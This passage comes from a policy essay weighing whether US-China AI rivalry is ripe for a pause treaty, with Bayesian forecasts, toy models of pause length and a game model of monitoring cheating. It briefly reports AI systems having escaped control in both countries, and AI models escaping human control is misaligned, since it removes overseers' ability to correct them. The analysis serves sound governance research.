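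If a halt by one side shows good faith, the order should have helped the talks. The Center for American Progress hoped it would, arguing that Washington's sudden readiness to restrict its own companies, through what the center called a secret licensing system, showed a willingness to act and might create an opening with China.

The public record contains no sign that it did. Beijing had already agreed to talk. A month after the order, the governments still had few details to announce, and the first exchange came only in September. Around the start of that month, the state broadcaster China Central Television published what many analysts took to be Beijing's two conditions for the talks: a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition, and proof that any rules would also bind American companies. The post singled out Anthropic, which Washington had just restricted.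 The Center for American Progress observed that the United States had already largely met the second condition. If so, Beijing either had not noticed or did not regard the June order as restraint.

It might not have, because the order used export controls, the same legal tool that Washington uses to keep chips from China, and a measure that keeps powerful technology from foreigners looks to them much like competition. Anthropic also objected that the vulnerability behind the order could be reproduced in rival systems, so the halt did not remove the danger.

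There is also no sign that the order made the two governments complacent and slowed the talks, as one would expect from the opposite inference about a pause. But the order is a poor test of both inferences, because it stopped people from using certain models but not from developing better ones, so it was not the kind of AI pause they concern. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer in July, when both paused training on new models after the break-ins, but they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Neither halt lasted long enough, or covered enough of the industry, for a rival government to change its plans.

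### How careful observers could disagree

Suppose two analysts had studied all this evidence in late November and applied Zartman's definition in good faith.

| Question | An analyst who calls the conflict ripe | An analyst who calls it unripe |
|---|---|---|
| Is the race hurting both sides? | Yes. Both have seen AI systems escape control, and both say they fear it. | Not enough. Both are still putting enormous resources into it. |
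| Does each side think it cannot win? | Yes, in effect. A lead is worthless if nobody can control the technology. | No. Washington is protecting its lead and Beijing is trying to close it. |
| Does each side see a way out? | Yes. They have a dialogue, a channel and a first agreement on military use. | No. Bessent says China would not pause, and Beijing doubts that American rules would bind American companies. |

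The two analysts disagree mainly about what the conflict is. The first thinks the United States and China face a common danger that neither can escape by racing, while the second thinks they are rivals competing for an advantage that one of them may win. Zartman wrote about the second kind of situation, and on the public evidence the American government still thinks it can win, so "unripe" is the better verdict. That verdict can still reasonably be doubted, because Bessent proposed a formal channel to China in the same week that Trump's government was publicly rejecting what Trump called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The government's private view may be closer to Bessent's diplomacy than to Trump's speeches.

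If the conflict was unripe, the talks are either a counterexample to the theory or not serious. Walter's test of seriousness is whether the parties make sacrifices, and the talks do not yet meet it. Setting up a channel requires almost no sacrifice, and neither government has given up anything it was known to want. The commitment on military decisions may matter, but Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and no one has described a way to check the new, broader commitment.

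Amir explains differently why these measures came first. He argues that a pause fails because each side must give up an advantage without being able to verify that the other is doing the same. He recommends crisis communication between the major powers and human authorization of lethal force because each side benefits from them whatever its rival does. A military that lets its own systems escalate without permission endangers itself first. The September and November results closely match this list. If Amir is right, governments can reach such agreements without a painful deadlock, and reaching them would be little evidence of whether they would accept limits that only work if both sides comply.

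The AI talks may also have resulted from a different conflict, the trade war. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, one contributor describes the May summit as a step in the governments' retreat from the confrontations of spring 2025, and credits it with starting to build institutions to deal with "mutual vulnerabilities". During the trade war, the United States raised tariffs and China cut supplies of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. Each could hurt the other but neither could make the other give in, which is much closer to a mutually hurting stalemate than anything in AI. Trade officials then led the AI talks, and the leaders dealt with AI at summits that also covered tariffs, farm goods and coal.

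On this reading, ripeness in one dispute led to talks about another. That would rescue the theory but leave it incomplete, because it does not specify which disputes can make talks about which others possible. On 1 July, before the Hugging Face attack, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) was already describing the leaders' planned meetings in Shenzhen and Miami. Their schedule was therefore enough to predict when they would next discuss AI, without a theory of negotiation.

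### How much an unfinished case can show

The lack of a treaty so far is almost no evidence that there won't be one. Of the three treaties that followed earlier weapons moratoria, the quickest took more than two years, and the new round of AI talks is only about seven months old. We also can't learn from a single pair of countries how often talks like these succeed, or what would have happened without the attack in July and the order in June.

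The talks could still produce a counterexample to the strict form of the theory if Washington eased its chip controls in return for Chinese limits on model releases, or if Beijing let foreign experts test its most capable systems, while leaders on both sides still said, and privately believed, that they were winning. Historians might need decades to establish what the leaders privately believed.

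The Miami summit gives supporters and critics of the theory a chance to record their predictions in advance. Reuters expects the leaders to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January, so the obvious guess is another small step on AI, or none. Before 14 December, analysts who think the conflict is ripe should write down which major concession they expect, from whom and by when, and those who think it is unripe should write down which concession would change their minds.

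## How much ripeness should change a forecast about an AI pause

Nobody has measured how often ripe rivalries produce arms treaties, so a forecaster using ripeness theory has to start from some other estimate of the chance of an AI agreement and decide how far to move it. Several such estimates and plans for an agreement exist, and most assume that alarm about AI would lead governments to negotiate.

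### Forecasts that start from alarm

In 2023 Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, estimated how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement regulating large AI training runs. Guest counted from a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The estimate was about four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years.

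This estimate has demanding conditions. Policy elites and the public in both countries must be alarmed, advocates must push hard for the agreement, the two governments must respond by negotiating seriously, and no catastrophe can come first. Guest put the chance of serious negotiation at about 40 per cent if the first two conditions are met.

The four years came mainly from five groups of past agreements.

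| Group | Weight | Average negotiation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

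The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster but also saw reasons for delay, so the final forecast was only half a year below the average. Without the safeguards agreements, under which countries accept international nuclear inspections, the average would be 3.3 years.

These groups contain only agreements that governments concluded, so they show how long successful negotiations take but not how often negotiations succeed. Guest looked for a set of past cases that would show how often proposed agreements happen, but found no good one. The 40 per cent comes from multiplying two personal judgements, 60 and 70 per cent. Guest also thought that alarm in only one of the two countries might be enough, because an alarmed government could offer the other something in return for agreeing. Under Zartman's definition, this would not count as ripe, because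 both sides must be hurting.

A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also from 2023, adopted Guest's four-year figure and tried to estimate when the alarm would come. Its author gave a 44 per cent chance that American policy elites were already alarmed enough. In another scenario, where that point was still two or three years away, the author gave a 60 per cent chance that it would come by 2026. That year is almost over, and it is hard to say whether the forecast came true, because the author set no test for how much alarm is enough.

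More recent work is mostly plans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit several existing models already exceed, and the halt might last decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist but believe it would appear if world leaders understood the danger. Until then, they propose smaller steps, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. They give no date or probability.

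In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released Plan A (Axios, *First look*, 2026), a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the scenario's turning point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A series of AI scares convinces the US government that it is losing control of the situation, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

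The group does not think this is likely. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that its members put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual members gave 3 to 15 per cent, and that their own analysis implied a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The two ranges may describe different events, since "something like it" covers more outcomes than the plan itself.

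Guest's forecast, the draft treaty and Plan A all rely on alarm to start the talks. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics and objects that it treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors. The two governments would also have to settle who keeps the lead. A deal that let Chinese companies catch up would appeal to China but probably be unacceptable to the United States. Chinese leaders would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The objection is serious because a common danger can make both governments want an agreement without making any particular agreement acceptable to both.

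Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has since changed his mind about the order of events. He told Lawfare in August that serious regulation in the US would make a deal with China more likely, and that he possibly regretted a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal. The plan now relies less on alarm and more on a way out, because China could see from American restraint that a slowdown is possible.

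None of these forecasts is independent evidence that ripeness predicts treaties, because any resemblance to the theory comes from assuming something like it at the start.

### What a sign of ripeness is worth

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance of an agreement, which is within the Plan A team's range. Then a possible sign of ripeness appears, such as leaders on both sides saying that the race cannot go on. Suppose this sign is present in 80 per cent of the cases that lead to an agreement and 50 per cent of those that do not. The last two percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for arms races.

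Of 1,000 such rivalries, 100 end in agreement, and 80 of those show the sign. Of the 900 that do not end in agreement, 450 also show it. So 530 rivalries show the sign, and 80 of them (15 per cent) end in agreement, compared with 20 of the 470 without it (4 per cent).

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of successes with the sign ÷ share of failures with it)

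The odds start at 1 to 9. If the sign is present, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and the odds rise to 1.6 to 9. If it is missing, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, and the odds fall to 0.4 to 9.

The absence of the sign changes the forecast proportionally more than its presence does, as one would expect of a necessary condition. Even if Zartman were exactly right and observers could recognize ripeness perfectly, so that every agreement showed the sign, seeing it would raise the chance of an agreement from 10 to only 18 per cent if half the failures showed it too. Not seeing it would lower the chance to zero. The sign would be strong evidence for an agreement only if it were rare among failures. If 80 per cent of agreements but only 10 per cent of failures showed it, seeing it would raise the chance from 10 to 47 per cent.

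On the original figures, an analyst who thinks the contest between the United States and China is ripe should therefore put the chance of a treaty at 15 per cent, and one who thinks it is unripe should put it at 4 per cent. Neither should be confident that a treaty is coming. They may disagree more about the starting estimate than about ripeness. The sign of ripeness would raise a starting estimate of 5 per cent to 8 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to 29 per cent.

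A forecaster who sees several signs should not count the same evidence twice. Two independent signs of this strength would raise the chance from 10 to 22 per cent. But a single frightening incident can produce worried speeches in both capitals within a week, and newspaper articles declaring the moment ripe. The articles add almost no evidence if their writers are reacting to those speeches.

### How slower talks could still make a treaty more likely

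Arguments about a pause often confuse how soon a treaty would come with whether one would ever come. A toy model helps to separate the two questions. Its inputs are invented, so it can show how the answers might differ but can't estimate the chance of a treaty.

Suppose that agreements arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year while conditions are ripe and never arrive otherwise. At that rate the average wait would be four years if conditions were always ripe, which happens to match Guest's estimate. The chance of an agreement is then

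1 − e^(−r × s × T)

where r is the yearly rate, s is the share of the time when conditions are ripe, and T is the number of years before an agreement would come too late to matter.

Suppose that without a pause, the race leaves three years to reach an agreement, and conditions are ripe for half of that time. This gives 1.5 ripe years and a 31 per cent chance of an agreement. Now suppose that a pause extends the time to eight years but lowers the pressure, so conditions are ripe only a fifth of the time. This gives 1.6 ripe years and a 33 per cent chance.

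The pause makes the talks much slower. After three years, the chance that they have produced an agreement is 14 per cent with the pause and 31 per cent without it. The chance with the pause catches up only after seven and a half years. Someone who checked after three years would therefore be wrong to conclude from the slower pace that the pause had reduced the talks' eventual chance of success.

The pause raises the chance of a treaty if conditions are ripe for more than 18.75 per cent of its length, and lowers that chance if they are ripe for less. At this break-even point, the number of ripe years is the same with or without the pause, so 8 × s = 3 × 0.5, where s is the ripe share of the pause. The rate at which agreements arrive cancels out.

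| Change to the inputs | Chance without a pause | Chance with a pause | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 33% | 18.75% |
| Agreements arrive at 0.1 a year | 14% | 15% | 18.75% |
| The pause gives five years, not eight | 31% | 22% | 30% |
| Conditions are ripe a tenth of the time during the pause | 31% | 18% | 18.75% |
| The race leaves five years, not three | 46% | 33% | 31.25% |
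| Conditions are ripe a quarter of the time without a pause | 17% | 33% | 9.4% |

Small changes in these guesses can reverse the answer, and no study of ripeness is nearly precise enough to tell whether conditions are ripe 15 or 20 per cent of the time. The number of years available matters as much as ripeness, and it depends mainly on how fast AI develops. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right and a treaty has to come before then, negotiators would have only about two years, the bottom of Guest's range for reaching an agreement.

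Two changes to the model strengthen the case for a pause. The first is to assume that negotiators need at least two years before they can sign anything. That leaves one useful year without a pause and six with one, so the chances of an agreement become 12 and 26 per cent respectively. The second is to treat ripeness as less strictly necessary, which makes the extra time worth more. The biological weapons and test ban treaties seem to have been agreed when conditions were unripe. If such agreements arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year in unripe periods, the chance is 36 per cent without a pause and 51 per cent with one.

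The possibility that the pause breaks down, however, lowers the chance of an agreement. If the pause had the 48 per cent chance of failing over ten years that Friedman reports for Plan A, and no treaty were possible after a failure, the chance of an agreement would drop from 33 to 26 per cent.

It is more realistic to assume that the race would resume after the pause. A five-year pause with conditions ripe a fifth of the time would add one ripe year. If the original three-year race followed, the total would be 2.5 ripe years and the chance of a treaty would be 46 per cent. However relaxed the two governments became during the pause, it could reduce the chance of a treaty in this model only if the later race were shorter or less conducive to talks. If that race lasted one year instead of three, the total would be 1.5 ripe years, the same as with no pause.

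### Whether a pause removes the pressure

A later race would likely be shorter because companies would probably keep building data centers during a pause. 80,000 Hours quotes Kokotajlo's warning that if an agreement broke down, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models how this growth affects the pressure during the pause, using a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need twelve months to catch up rather than six, because at first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and there is less to learn from them as the gap closes.

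Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their best systems stays the same, but their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country that cheated after a year could do research twice as fast as at the start. A follower that began cheating on the first day would catch up in 12 months. If it waited a year, it would then need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, only 5.7.

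The leader's government would therefore have more to worry about each month, even though no new models were appearing. This counts against the premise that a pause necessarily removes the pressure. But the new fear is that the other side will cheat, which makes it harder to trust that side to keep a treaty. In Zartman's terms, the situation hurts the government more, but the government also finds it harder to believe there is a way out.

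Gan uses a simple game to calculate when the fear of cheating would make an agreement unsustainable. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time and 1.0 if somebody does, because the other side then restarts. Suppose that inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and have w months in which to catch a cheat. The chance of escaping is e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if

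3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. As w shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, where m is the number of discoveries a month, and each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Neither country would therefore pay for more than about 0.056 discoveries a month, and at that rate they need at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 19 of the pause, and after that the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

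The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement could last until month 11. An agreement that also committed both countries to the same verified safety research could last until month 25, because cooperation would be worth more to them. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too soon for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

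Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 19 is not a forecast. The model also concerns keeping an agreement, not starting talks, and it assumes that computing power keeps growing, although companies might invest less during a pause. Being overtaken may not be decisive. In one version, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and passes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first.

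More fear of a race can make an agreement impossible. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race that starts immediately has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous, which makes the threat believable and an agreement possible. By month 10, the shrinking catch-up time makes the agreement too burdensome, so it is possible for only about four months.

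Plan A would address the growth of computing power by having each country build its new data centers where the other could easily seize or destroy them, so neither could use them to race if the deal failed. American ones might go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Friedman objects that this could encourage a country to strike first, or to destroy valuable equipment because of a false alarm. Limiting the number of new chips would address the growth more directly, but governments would have to give up more, so it might take longer to negotiate.

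### Unilateral, agreed and imposed pauses

A pause by the United States alone would probably be too short to negotiate a treaty. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and in Gan's model it takes twelve. The short end of Guest's range for negotiating a treaty is two years. A unilateral pause could still help to open talks, but the US government would probably have to end it, give up its lead or persuade China to join before negotiators could finish a treaty.

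In the toy model, adding a one-year pause before the original three-year race, with conditions ripe a fifth of the time during the pause, would raise the chance of a treaty from 31 to 35 per cent. That small gain would disappear if the pause also reduced how often conditions were ripe during the race, from half the time to less than 43 per cent. A pause could easily have that effect by letting China catch up. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the plan expects China to sign partly from fear of falling behind.

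Kokotajlo gives two reasons to be more hopeful. The first is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's. The second, he says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is that the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons are a precedent for a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. He adds that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons to the country that owns it. If American leaders believed that, they might want to pause whatever China did. Beijing would then have more reason to think the pause was sincere, but less reason to offer anything in return.

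An agreed pause could last longer, because neither side would fall behind a rival that was still advancing. But the pause is already an agreement, so a forecaster has to say whether it counts. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which the two governments declare their computing power and stop training new models, then spend a long period negotiating permanent rules. That pause would fulfil a forecast of any binding limit on AI, but not a forecast of permanent rules. Comparing agreed pauses with other kinds would also be misleading, because governments that can agree to stop are already unusually willing to cooperate. A treaty would be more likely to follow even if the pause contributed nothing.

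Negotiators can design an agreed pause to keep some pressure on themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limiting training for a fixed period, after which a new international organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. An expiry date could give negotiators a deadline, as the American cutoff of 1996 did in the test ban talks. It would also give AI companies a date to prepare for, and Finke warns that they could spend the pause getting ready to resume at full speed. In Gan's model, a restart scheduled early enough also limits the damage from cheating, because the leader would start again before the follower could overtake it.

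A pause that one side imposes on the other hurts only the side that has to pause. The closest existing example is the American restriction on advanced chips, which slows China without stopping it. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, for instance through better security at American laboratories, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Neither measure makes the leader worse off, so neither creates a stalemate that hurts both sides.

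Restrictions can still give the weaker side a reason to talk. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls on chips lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the meeting made no meaningful progress. The controls had given China a reason to negotiate about chips rather than extreme risks.
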